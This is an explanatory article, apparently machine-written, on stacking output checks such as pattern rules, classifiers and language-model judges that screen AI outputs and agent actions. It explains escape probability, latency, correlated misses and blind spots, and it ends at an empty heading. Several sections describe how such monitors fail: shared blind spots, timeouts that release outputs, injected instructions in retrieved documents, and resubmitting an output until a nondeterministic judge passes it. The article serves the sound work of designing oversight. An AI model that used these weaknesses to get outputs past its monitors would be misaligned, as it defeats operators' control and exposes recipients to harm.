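# Stacking independent output checks: escape probability and added latency in series and in parallel

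## Output checks, and what "series" and "parallel" mean

An output check is a program, classifier or model that reads all or part of an AI system's output and either passes it or raises an alarm. It sits between the system and the recipient, which may be a person reading a chat reply or a computer about to run a command the system wrote. A bad output is one that the operator's stated policy forbids. Checks miss some bad outputs, so operators often use a stack, which is a set of checks on the same output, and block the output if any check raises an alarm. Adding a check to a stack should make a bad output less likely to get past all of them, but it also adds waiting time, false alarms and computation. The waiting time depends heavily on whether the checks run one after another or at the same time.

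The simplest checks are pattern rules. A program compares the output with a list of regular expressions, templates that each describe a family of strings, and raises an alarm on a match. Pattern rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they miss any wording that nobody wrote a rule for. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured a layer of 174 such expressions that checks the actions proposed by an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as a command line or a database.

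A small classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give the output a score. The operator picks the score above which it raises an alarm. A guard model is a language model, usually smaller than the one it watches, fine-tuned to sort text into the categories of a policy. The slowest kind of check is usually a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, which receives the output along with written instructions and returns a verdict. The judges in Yang's study were four chat models, which saw the type of action, the tool, the content and the parameters, and rated five dimensions of risk before giving their verdict. The distinctions between these kinds are loose, since a guard model is roughly a judge trained for a narrower task, but they don't affect the stacking calculations, which require only each check's running time, its two error rates, and some knowledge of how its errors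 overlap with those of the other checks.

### Misses and false alarms

A check's miss rate, m, is the probability that it passes a bad output. Its false alarm rate, f, is the probability that it raises an alarm on a good output. The two rates have different denominators. Yang had 1,119 labelled actions, and counted misses over the 560 labelled "block" and false alarms over the 379 labelled "allow". Neither count included the remaining 180, which were labelled "warn".

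Judging a check requires both rates. When Claude Sonnet 5 served as a judge in that study, it missed 95 of the 560 bad actions and raised 4 false alarms on the 379 good ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. Which of them is the better check depends on how harmful a miss is to the operator compared with a false alarm.

A check's miss rate also depends on the mix of bad outputs it is measured on. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of bad actions in each of two collections, one of which its developers had used for tuning and the other for finding missing rules. In a third collection, on cloud services and similar infrastructure that the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. So "m = 0.2" means that a check misses 20% of the bad outputs in a particular mix.

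Some checks have more than two possible verdicts, which complicates the definition. One of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, returned "review" on 47 of the 560 bad actions, meaning that a human should look. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a failure to stop the action. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reported both figures. For an operator, "review" is an alarm if a person actually holds the output back and a pass if nobody is there to look.

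The share of bad outputs before any check runs is π. The escape probability, P, is the probability that a bad output passes the whole arrangement of checks. The operator sets a maximum for P, called the target escape rate, ε.

### The any-alarm rule

Under the any-alarm rule, the system blocks an output if at least one check raises an alarm. A bad output therefore escapes only if every check misses it. The drawback is that a single false alarm blocks a good output. Other rules include blocking only when two out of three checks raise alarms, and escalation, in which a later check examines only the outputs that an earlier check flagged or could not clearly classify. These rules have different escape probabilities.

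The running example uses four checks, A through D. The checks and their numbers are invented, but A could be a set of pattern rules and D a language model judge.

| Check | Running time | Miss rate (m) | False alarm rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ms | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| B | 50 ms | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| C | 150 ms | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| D | 800 ms | 0.05 | 1% |

If the four checks miss independently, the stack's escape probability is P = 0.0005, or 5 in every 10,000 bad outputs. This rate is per bad output, not per output overall. If 1% of outputs are bad (π = 0.01), a million outputs contain about 10,000 bad ones, and about 5 of those escape.

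Checks run in series when each one starts after the previous one has passed the output, and in parallel when they all start at the same time on the same output. Added latency is the time between when an output could have been shown and when the checks allow it. In the four-check example, it is 1,005 ms in series and 800 ms in parallel.

The escape probability is the same in series and in parallel. Suppose A and C would pass a bad output and B and D would flag it. When the checks run in series in the order A, B, C, D, the alarm comes from B after 55 ms, and C and D never run. In the reverse order, it comes from D after 800 ms. In parallel, it comes from B after 50 ms. The system blocks the output in all three cases. If all four checks would pass a bad output, the system releases it after 1,005 ms in series, whatever the order, and after 800 ms in parallel. In general, the system releases an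 output exactly when all n verdicts are passes, and the order in which the verdicts arrive does not change whether they are all passes. Stopping at the first alarm skips only verdicts that could no longer change the result. This argument does not require the checks to be independent, and it also applies to false alarms.

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, reach the same result for pairs of medical tests. They use sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects (1 − m in the notation above), and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it clears (1 − f). For a given rule for combining the results, sensitivity and specificity are the same whether the tests run together or in sequence. Running them in sequence uses fewer tests, but running them together avoids a long wait between slow laboratory tests.

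The result holds under two conditions. The first is that the verdicts are fixed, meaning that a check would say the same about an output no matter when it ran or what the other checks had said. If D receives B's score as part of its instructions, or if one check edits the text before the next one reads it, order can matter. (A judge whose answers vary from run to run does no harm here, provided that the variation has nothing to do with timing.)

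The other condition is that no time limit cuts a check off. Suppose the operator releases any output after 900 ms unless an alarm has come in by then. In parallel, all four checks finish in time. In series, D does not finish, so the operator releases the bad outputs that only D would have caught, and the escape probability rises from 0.0005 to 0.01.

### Three vocabularies

"Series" and "parallel" have at least two other established meanings, and both turn up in writing about layered safeguards.

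| Use | "Series" | "Parallel" | A stack under the any-alarm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution timing (the sense used here) | each check starts when the one before it has passed the output | all checks start together | can be either |
| Reliability diagrams | the system fails if any one component fails | the system works as long as one component works | is parallel, as a barrier against bad outputs |
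| Medical testing, common usage | the result is positive only if all tests are positive | the result is positive if at least one test is | is parallel |

Engineers draw a reliability block diagram to work out whether a system still functions when some of its parts fail. Each part is a block, and the system works if a path of working blocks leads from one end to the other. Redundant parts are drawn as parallel branches, because any one of them is enough to complete the path. The diagram doesn't show timing. Checks under the any-alarm rule are redundant barriers against a bad output, so they are drawn in parallel even when they run one after another. But a good output gets through only if every check passes it, so in a diagram of successful release the same four checks are in series.

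In medicine the words usually name a rule for combining results. *Screening for Dementia in Older Adults*, which compares four short cognitive tests, calls a combination serial if it is positive only when all the tests are positive, and parallel if it is positive when at least one is. With all four tests in parallel, sensitivity reached 99.55%, at the lowest specificity of any parallel combination. With all four in serial, specificity reached 94.07% and sensitivity was low. The epidemiology consultancy Ausvet builds the same convention into an online calculator. For two independent tests with sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ it gives

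Se(series) = Se₁ × Se₂

Se(parallel) = 1 − (1 − Se₁) × (1 − Se₂)

and cites two textbooks, one of them Sergeant and Perkins's *Epidemiology for Field Veterinarians* (2016). Since 1 − Se is a miss rate, the parallel formula is the any-alarm rule for two checks.

This usage has little to do with timing. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions*, a study of tests for Chagas disease in pregnant women in Colombia, reports six "parallel" and twelve "serial" combinations, all calculated afterwards from the same individual results rather than run as procedures. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, on dairy herds, uses the more careful phrases "serial reading" and "parallel reading", which make it clear that the difference lies in how one interprets the results.

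Medical usage varies, though. Radiopaedia's *Sensitivity and specificity of multiple tests* separates the choice between "and" and "or" from the choice between parallel and serial timing. Böttcher and colleagues do the same, which gives four cases. In their terms, a stack of output checks that run one after another is "series OR". Their examples from COVID-19 antibody surveys include a parallel OR protocol with four tests in Santiago, Chile, and a series AND protocol in Norrbotten County, Sweden, but none of series OR.

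Series AND is popular in medicine because it limits how many people need the second test. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, which discusses neglected tropical diseases, describes using a sensitive first test to pick out everyone who might be infected. Only those people take a second, more specific test, which can therefore be expensive. A stack of output checks does the opposite, sending an output to the next check only if the previous check has passed it.

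Mixing up the conventions leads to large errors. The two tests in that paper's illustration have sensitivities of 95% and 80%. If they err independently, the all-positive rule misses 24% of infected people, and the any-positive rule misses 1%. In the four-check example, a reader who took "in series" in its usual medical sense would think the system blocks an output only when A, B, C and D all raise an alarm, and would calculate an escape probability of 0.658 instead of 0.0005.

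### Where the idea of layered barriers comes from

The best-known picture of layered protection is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, describes each defence in a hazardous system as a slice of cheese with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. According to the history in *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), the model took about ten years to reach its familiar form, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

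Reason wrote that mishaps, "far from being random", tend to fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. He also traced some holes to what he called latent conditions, decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures that can leave long-lasting weaknesses in the defences. One such decision could plausibly put a hole in the same place in several slices. Retellings tend to make the holes random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, for example, describes them as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they align by chance. That reading makes it natural to multiply the layers' failure rates together, but Reason's own text gives less support for doing so.

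Companies in the chemical industry developed layer of protection analysis during the 1990s as a simplified way to estimate risk, and a 2001 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) set out the method. The analyst selects one accident scenario and estimates how often its starting event occurs. The analyst then estimates each protection layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer fails when needed. Combining these numbers gives the frequency of the accident, which the analyst uses to decide whether the plant needs another layer. The same calculation applies to a stack of output checks, with the rate of bad outputs replacing the frequency of the starting event and miss rates replacing the probabilities of failure on demand.

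The method requires each layer to meet CCPS's definition of an independent protection layer, which must be able to stop the scenario regardless of what started it and of what any other layer does. CCPS lists independence first among a layer's core attributes. According to *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015), a layer that fails this condition should earn no credit for reducing risk. In the article's view, this rule is too pessimistic for layers that are partly dependent, but treating them as independent is too optimistic. Partly dependent layers are common. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) describes "almost" independent layers, which have separate components but share the plant's compressed air, electricity or cooling water.

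## How the escape probability falls, and how many checks a target needs

Multiplying miss rates together, as layer of protection analysis does with failure probabilities, rests on one assumption, which enters through the chain rule of conditional probability. Let M₁ be the event that check 1 misses a bad output, M₂ the event that check 2 misses it, and so on. Pr(M₂ | M₁) is the probability that check 2 misses the output given that check 1 has missed it. P is the probability that all n of these misses happen, so

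P = Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁) × Pr(M₃ | M₁, M₂) × … × Pr(Mₙ | M₁, …, Mₙ₋₁)

This holds for any set of checks, related or not. The first factor is m₁. The second factor is not m₂ but check 2's miss rate on the outputs that got past check 1, and these may be harder to recognise than the average bad output. Independence means that earlier misses tell us nothing about later ones, so that Pr(M₂ | M₁) equals m₂, and likewise for every later factor. Only then does the chain become the product formula:

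P = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If all the checks have the same miss rate m, this is P = mⁿ.

Suppose 10,000 bad outputs reach the four checks in the example. A passes 5,000 of them, B passes 1,000 of those, C passes 100 and D passes 5, so P = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The last step assumes that D misses 5% of the 100 outputs that A, B and C all missed, just as it misses 5% of bad outputs overall. But D could miss 30 of those 100 and still have an overall miss rate of 5%, and P would then be 0.003, six times as high.

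The checks must be independent as a group, not only in pairs, so testing them two at a time is not enough. Suppose bad outputs come in four equally common kinds. Check 1 misses kinds 1 and 2, check 2 misses kinds 1 and 3, and check 3 misses kinds 1 and 4. Each check misses half of the bad outputs, and each pair misses a quarter, as the product formula predicts. The formula predicts that all three together will miss an eighth, but they miss a quarter because none of them catches kind 1.

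If we don't know how the misses overlap, we can say only that P is at most the smallest miss rate in the stack, because anything that escapes must get past the best check. Eslamimehr (2026) proves both this bound and the product formula in *SAGE*, a design for layered safeguards around generative AI. For the four-check example, the bound is 0.05, a hundred times the product. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the gap with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent, but 0.1 if each fails exactly when the others do. Real checks vary in how closely they match the product formula. Yang's rule layer and one judge together missed 1.3% of bad actions, where the formula predicted 1.4%, but two of the judges together missed 5.2%, where it predicted 1.1%. The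 formulas that follow assume independence.

The miss rates in the product must also refer to the same kind of bad output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the invented example of an insurance assistant protected by the model's own refusals, a classifier on the input and a filter on the output. Against a direct injection, a user's message that tries to override the system's rules, the three layers have miss rates of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so 6% of attempts succeed. When the malicious instruction is in a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier rarely detects it. The success rate is 80% with the model alone, 76% with the classifier added and 42% with the output filter as well. Requests for documents that the user has no right to see get past all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents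 stops them. A check that never catches one kind of bad output has m = 1 for that kind and doesn't lower its escape probability, however well the check performs on other kinds.

### From a target to a number of checks

For equal checks, the target requires mⁿ ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives n × ln m ≤ ln ε. Since ln m is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln ε / ln m, rounded up to a whole number

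For a target escape rate of 0.0001, or one bad output in 10,000, this gives:

| Miss rate of each check (m) | ln ε / ln m | Checks needed | Escape probability reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.29 | 14 | 0.000061 |
| 0.3 | 7.65 | 8 | 0.000066 |
| 0.2 | 5.72 | 6 | 0.000064 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3.07 | 4 | 0.00000625 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.0001 |

Because the number of checks is rounded up to a whole number, a better check can leave it unchanged. Checks with m = 0.05 miss half as often as checks with m = 0.1, but the target requires four in either case, because three checks at m = 0.05 only lower the escape probability to 0.000125. At m = 0.046, three would be enough. Before rounding, making the target ten times stricter adds 3.3 checks at m = 0.5, one check at m = 0.1 and half a check at m = 0.01.

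Very weak checks are of little use even when they are fully independent. With m = 0.9, it would take 88 of them to reach the same target. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) distinguishes a barrier's independence from its effectiveness in its discussion of layered protection at the Large Hadron Collider. It notes that a fully independent barrier may still fail too often, or act too late, to reduce the risk enough.

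Yang also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate how many independent checks would produce a stack's measured joint miss rate if each missed at the geometric mean of the stack's individual miss rates. In the four-check example, the geometric mean is 0.15. If the stack actually let through 0.5% of bad outputs instead of the predicted 0.05%, its four checks would be equivalent to 2.8 independent ones.

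### Unequal checks

Real stacks usually mix strong and weak checks. Taking logarithms of the product formula turns the multiplication into a sum, and the target becomes

ln(1/m₁) + ln(1/m₂) + … + ln(1/mₙ) ≥ ln(1/ε)

Each check contributes a fixed amount, regardless of its position or the other checks. In the four-check example, A contributes 0.69, B 1.61, C 2.30 and D 3.00, for a total of 7.60. A target of 0.0001 requires 9.21, so the stack is 1.61 short. Another independent check as good as B would make up exactly that amount. Two more like A would bring P down to 0.000125, slightly above the target.

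Water regulators use the same sum with base-10 logarithms. One "log" of removal cuts the number of organisms to a tenth. California's rule for turning wastewater into drinking water requires 12 logs for viruses and 10 each for the parasites *Giardia* and *Cryptosporidium*, as Gerba, Bright and Betancourt (2021) explain in *Virus Reduction Credits for Viruses*. The California Water Boards start from the highest density of organisms they expect in raw sewage and calculate the reduction needed to keep a person's risk of infection to 1 in 10,000 a year. Each validated treatment barrier can earn credit towards the total.

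But no single process can earn more than 6 logs, so the virus target takes at least two processes. An operator of output checks could adopt a similar cap to avoid relying too much on one good test result. With a cap of one log per check, D would count as having a miss rate of 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the planning figure for the four-check example would be 0.001 instead of 0.0005.

### Smaller gains and larger errors

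Each additional equal check cuts the escape probability by the same proportion but removes fewer bad outputs than the one before. The nth check removes a share

mⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − m)

of all bad outputs. With m = 0.1 and 10,000 bad outputs, the first check catches 9,000, the second 900, the third 90 and the fourth 9. The false alarms that each new check brings do not shrink at anything like this rate, which limits how far stacking can go.

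The same effect can make a good check look useless in an alarm log. If the four checks in the example run in series in the order A, B, C, D, they catch 5,000, 4,000, 900 and 95 of the 10,000 bad outputs. In the reverse order, D catches 9,500 and A catches 5. An operator who removed the check with the fewest catches would remove D in the first case and A in the second. In any order, removing A doubles the escape probability, while removing D multiplies it by 20.

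Errors in the miss rates compound with each added check. Suppose an operator estimates m = 0.10 for each of four checks, but the true value is 0.12. The operator expects P = 0.0001 and gets 0.000207, which is 1.2⁴ = 2.07 times the estimate. The error grows more in stacks of many weak checks. If each of the 14 checks in the first row of the table missed 60% of bad outputs instead of 50%, P would be almost 13 times the estimate.

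An error of that size is easy to make. If a check misses 10% of 560 bad outputs, the size of Yang's set, an approximate 95% interval for its true miss rate runs from 7.5% to 12.5%. With four independent checks, sampling errors will partly cancel, since some estimates will be too high and others too low. Errors with a common source don't cancel, so if the test set is easier than real traffic, every check looks better than it is, and multiplying the miss rates compounds the errors. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an Indian deployment whose operator has only the miss rates for English.

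Miss rates also change between measurements. A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 of the 560 bad actions in one of Yang's collections and 21 in a later one. That difference alone would change a predicted P by a factor of 1.8. Yang also requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them, and for 36 of those the only sign of the substitution was a field naming the model that served the call. An operator who does not record that field may be using a different model's miss rate.

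### From incidents to an escape rate

Operators are more likely to have a view about how many incidents they can tolerate than about ε. If a system produces N outputs a day and a share π of them are bad, then

expected escapes per day = N × π × P

With 10 million outputs a day and π = 0.0001, there are 1,000 bad outputs a day. The four checks in the example let through one every two days on average. An operator who will accept one escape in 30 days can let through one in 30,000 bad outputs, so ε is about 0.000033. Meeting that target takes five checks at m = 0.1, which would let through one bad output every 100 days on average. The operator could instead keep the four existing checks and add an independent fifth with a miss rate of at most 1/15, or about 0.067.

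Safety engineers in the process industries do a similar conversion. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes how an analyst calculates the risk reduction needed to meet a target accident frequency and expresses it as a probability of failure on demand. If several starting events can lead to the same accident, the analyst can apply the method to each.

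The equivalent for output checks is to calculate the escapes for each kind of bad output and add them up. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 bad outputs a day, there are 10 in a language that only D can read. A, B and C pass all 10 and D misses 5%, so another 0.5 escape each day, as many as from the other 1,000.

The calculation depends on π, which operators may know only roughly. An error in π enters the result only once, not once per check like an error common to all the miss rates. But π can vary a lot over time, and a few bad days can account for most of the escapes. Gerba and colleagues describe this problem in water treatment, where the days with the highest pathogen loads contribute most to the annual risk. Allowing for variability, they estimate that viruses need a reduction of more than 14 logs instead of 12.

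Measuring a very small P directly takes a very large test. To be 95% confident that P is below 0.000033, an operator would have to run about 90,000 independent bad outputs through the stack with no escapes. Measuring each check's miss rate on a few hundred bad outputs and multiplying the rates needs far fewer bad outputs, but the estimate is reliable only if the checks miss bad outputs independently of one another.

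### Repeated tries

A small escape probability can still add up to a likely escape over many attempts. If K bad outputs are fresh and independent, the chance that none escapes is (1 − P)ᴷ, so

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − P)ᴷ

For P = 0.001 and K = 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one escape is 63%. With the four-check example's P of 0.0005, the chance is 39% over 1,000 tries and reaches 50% after about 1,386. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 tries, P must be about 0.00001, which requires five checks at m = 0.1.

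A target of "one escape in 30 days" is weaker than it may sound. At ε = 1/30,000 and 30,000 bad outputs, the expected number of escapes is one, but the formula again gives a 63% chance of at least one. An operator who wants a 95% chance of no escapes in 30 days needs ε of about 0.0000017, which takes six checks at m = 0.1.

Tries do not all have the same chance of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how likely individual prompts are to draw a harmful answer from a model. They sampled many answers to the same prompt and found that many prompts which seemed ineffective did produce the harmful answer occasionally. If the tries have success probabilities p₁ to p_K, the chance of at least one success is

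1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_K)

For a given average success probability, the chance of at least one success is lowest when all the tries have the same probability. Two tries at 0.5 each produce at least one success 75% of the time, while one try at 1 and one at 0 always produce one.

Much of the risk in a large deployment therefore comes from a few prompts that a small test will probably not include. Jones and colleagues tried to predict this risk by fitting a line to the ten highest-risk prompts in a test (on a transformed scale) and extending the line to larger numbers of prompts. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They tested a model's answers rather than a stack of checks, but a small test will probably also not include the rarest outputs that a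 stack misses.

### Asking the same check again

A deterministic check, such as a pattern rule, always returns the same result for the same output, so neither an attacker who resubmits a blocked output nor an operator who runs the check twice gains anything. In the formula for repeated tries, K is therefore the number of different bad outputs, not the number of submissions.

Language model judges are often not deterministic. Their answers depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Let q be the probability that a judge misses a particular bad output on a single call. The judge's miss rate m is the average of q over all bad outputs. If two calls differ only in their random draws, both miss a given output with probability q², so over all bad outputs

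joint miss rate of two calls = average of q² = m² + variance of q

The product m² is correct only if q is the same for every bad output. At the other extreme, the judge always misses some bad outputs and never misses the rest. The joint miss rate is then m, because the second call catches nothing that the first one missed.

Suppose a judge always misses 8% of bad outputs, misses another 4% half the time and always catches the remaining 88%. Its overall miss rate is 10%. Calling it twice under the any-alarm rule lowers the miss rate to 9%, compared with 1% if the two calls' misses were independent, and no number of calls can lower it below 8%. An attacker who can resubmit the same output gets a new random draw each time. If the output is in the 4% group, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five submissions gets past the judge.

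Studies suggest that judges' verdicts are closer to this pattern than to independent draws, although most of the evidence comes from grading answers and essays, not from blocking bad outputs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers at temperature 1.0. They changed their verdicts about 14% of the time on average, but on many questions they never did, and on others their verdicts were close to a coin flip. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

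A judge can also repeat the same mistake consistently. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges at temperature 0, with caching turned off so that each call produced a new answer. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-consistency while strongly favouring answers based on their position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges that scored each response three times. The judge that gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases agreed less with human raters than the one that did so in 92.3%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that the judges' harshness hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.7, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

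Rewording the instructions for the second call might help more than repeating them, but it tests whether the judge is stable across wordings, not across repeated calls. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) measures the two separately and finds that a judge can become steadier in one while becoming less steady in the other. An operator who wants to count a reworded call as a second check should run both versions on the same labelled bad outputs and count how many they both miss.

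## When checks miss the same outputs

An operator who has run two checks on the same labelled bad outputs can write the results down as two columns, with a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The correlation between the columns, φ (phi), measures how much the misses coincide. It is 0 if the checks miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same outputs. A negative φ means that they share fewer misses than independent checks would. The escape probability of the two checks is exactly

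P = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

This formula is the definition of correlation, solved for P. The product of the two columns is 1 only where both checks miss, so its average is P, and the covariance of the columns is P − m₁m₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(m₁(1 − m₁)) and √(m₂(1 − m₂)), gives φ.

For checks B and C in the four-check example, with miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the formula becomes P = 0.02 + 0.12φ. At φ = 0.4, P is 0.068, more than three times the product of the miss rates.

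The same correlation does proportionally more damage to better checks. If both checks have miss rate m, then

P / m² = 1 + φ × (1 − m) / m

With φ = 0.1, a weak correlation in most fields, P is 1.1 times the product at m = 0.5, 1.9 times at m = 0.1 and 10.9 times at m = 0.01.

Values of φ from different pairs of checks are hard to compare, because φ can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. For B and C the highest possible value is 0.67, which occurs when B misses everything C misses. The maximum for any pair is √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁))), where m₁ is the smaller miss rate and m₂ is the larger. Yang therefore reports both the raw φ and φ as a fraction of its maximum.

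### Bounds that need no assumption

Without any information about how the misses overlap, the miss rates still confine P to a range:

1 − [(1 − m₁) + (1 − m₂) + … + (1 − mₙ)] ≤ P ≤ the smallest of m₁, …, mₙ

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. The upper bound is again the miss rate of the best check. The lower bound comes from adding up the catch rates. If two checks catch 40% and 50% of bad outputs, they catch at most 90% between them, so at least 10% escape. In the four-check example the catch rates add up to 315%, so the lower limit is 0 and P can be anything from 0 to 0.05.

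A measurement on part of a stack can tighten the upper bound. If 2% of bad outputs get past both C and D, then at most 2% can get past all four checks, whatever A and B catch. To go further, we need either a joint measurement of the whole stack or a model of why the misses overlap.

### A blind spot common to every check

In the simplest model, every check misses the same share c of bad outputs, and the checks miss the rest independently. Each check's miss rate m includes the blind spot, so its miss rate on the other outputs is (m − c)/(1 − c), and

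P = c + (1 − c) × ((m − c)/(1 − c))ⁿ

With m = 0.1 and c = 0.02, two checks give P = 0.0265. Three give 0.0205, compared with 0.001 from the product formula, and a fourth lowers P only to 0.02004. Adding more checks cannot bring P below 0.02, because every check misses the outputs in the blind spot.

Reliability engineers use a related measure, the beta factor, which Yang describes as the probability that a common cause also disables the other channels. In this model it is c/m, which is 0.2 in the example because a fifth of each check's misses fall in the blind spot.

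The checks might share a blind spot, such as a language none of them can read or a category of bad output that every developer overlooked. They can also fail together for a reason unrelated to what they look for, as when an overloaded server makes them all time out and the operator releases the output anyway.

Suppose all four checks in the example miss the same 1% of bad outputs, while each check's overall miss rate stays the same. The escape probability P rises from 0.0005 to 0.0103. With 1,000 bad outputs a day, about ten escape each day instead of one every two days.

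Much smaller blind spots also matter, and a test can easily miss them. If c is only 0.001, three checks with m = 0.1 have an escape probability of 0.00197, nearly twice the product. A test set of 560 bad outputs has a 57% chance of containing none from the blind spot.

### Outputs that differ in difficulty

Misses can also overlap when every output is visible to at least one check. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this overlap for computer programs written separately to do the same job. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* identifies the model's key idea as variation in difficulty among the demands a program meets in use.

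For output checks, let θ be the difficulty of a particular bad output, defined as the share of all the checks an operator might have picked that would miss it. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the components are a random sample of independently designed ones. Under that assumption, n checks all miss an output of difficulty θ with probability θⁿ, and over all bad outputs

P = average of θⁿ

For two checks, the average of θ² is m² plus the variance of θ, as with repeated calls to one judge. The variance is positive unless all bad outputs are equally difficult. So even if separate teams build the checks without communicating, the checks will share more misses than the product formula predicts. Independent development makes the misses independent for any given output, but not across a mix of easy and difficult outputs.

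We use a beta distribution for θ because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. Beta(0.1, 0.9) has a mean of 0.1, so each check misses 10% of bad outputs on average. About 62% of bad outputs are very easy to catch, with θ below 0.01, while about 8% are hard enough that most checks would miss them. The table compares this case with independent checks and with the blind spot of 0.02, all at m = 0.1.

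| Checks (n) | Independent | Blind spot, c = 0.02 | Varying difficulty, Beta(0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0265 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0205 | 0.0385 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0200 | 0.0298 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0200 | 0.0132 |

With varying difficulty, P keeps falling towards zero but does so very slowly. Reaching 0.001 takes three independent checks, but about 176 checks here.

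The escape probability P no longer falls exponentially with the number of checks n, because early checks catch most of the easy bad outputs and leave the difficult ones for later checks. In the Beta(0.1, 0.9) case, the first check misses 10% of the bad outputs it sees, the second misses 55% of those that remain, the third 70% and the eleventh 92%. P would fall exponentially only if this miss rate stayed constant. Instead, it eventually falls roughly in proportion to n to the power −0.9, so doubling the number of checks cuts P by only a little under half.

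Checks of different kinds need not find the same outputs difficult. Suppose θ_R is an output's difficulty for pattern rules and θ_J its difficulty for language model judges. Then one rule layer and one judge together have

P = average of θ_R × θ_J = m_R × m_J + covariance of θ_R and θ_J

If the outputs that are hard for rules are of average difficulty for judges, the covariance is zero and the product formula holds. If they are easier than average for judges, P is below the product. This is a reason to combine checks that work in different ways, but only measurement can show whether two particular checks have a low covariance.

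### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

For three or more checks, P cannot be calculated from the miss rates and pairwise φ values alone. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* for models that answer the same questions, as a case of a classical fact about probabilities.

The miss rates of single checks and the correlations between pairs do not determine the escape probability of three or more checks, as the two models above show. With m = 0.1 and a blind spot of 0.02, each pair of checks has φ = 0.18. A difficulty distribution of Beta(0.444, 4) has the same m and φ, so no test of single checks or pairs could distinguish the two cases. But three checks have an escape probability of 0.0205 with the blind spot and 0.0101 with varying difficulty, and for ten checks the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.00027. If we allow any pattern of overlap, three checks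 with these miss rates and correlations could have a P anywhere from 0 to 0.0265.

A popular way to model shared misses is to assume that a hidden normally distributed factor affects all the checks. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) models the errors of language models this way and shows that even the best method of combining their answers has an error rate that levels off above zero as models are added. This limit does not apply to escapes under the any-alarm rule, because it covers errors on both true and false statements, whereas a bad output escapes only if every check misses it. In this model, the chance of an escape approaches zero as checks are added, but the number of false alarms grows.

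### A test with 27 programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in N-version programming long before anyone stacked checks on language models. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently. Each version went through one million automated tests, according to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle. The individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this program at the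 99% confidence level.

Their count includes any test on which more than one version failed, so it differs from the escape probability of a stack, which lets a bad output through only if all its checks miss it. They limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Advocates of the method argued that better development practice could make failures independent, and Knight and Leveson replied that the claim needed experimental support. *Modeling software design diversity*, a later tutorial, holds that independence between versions cannot be assumed and that engineers have to assess the actual dependence, which is hard.

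### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

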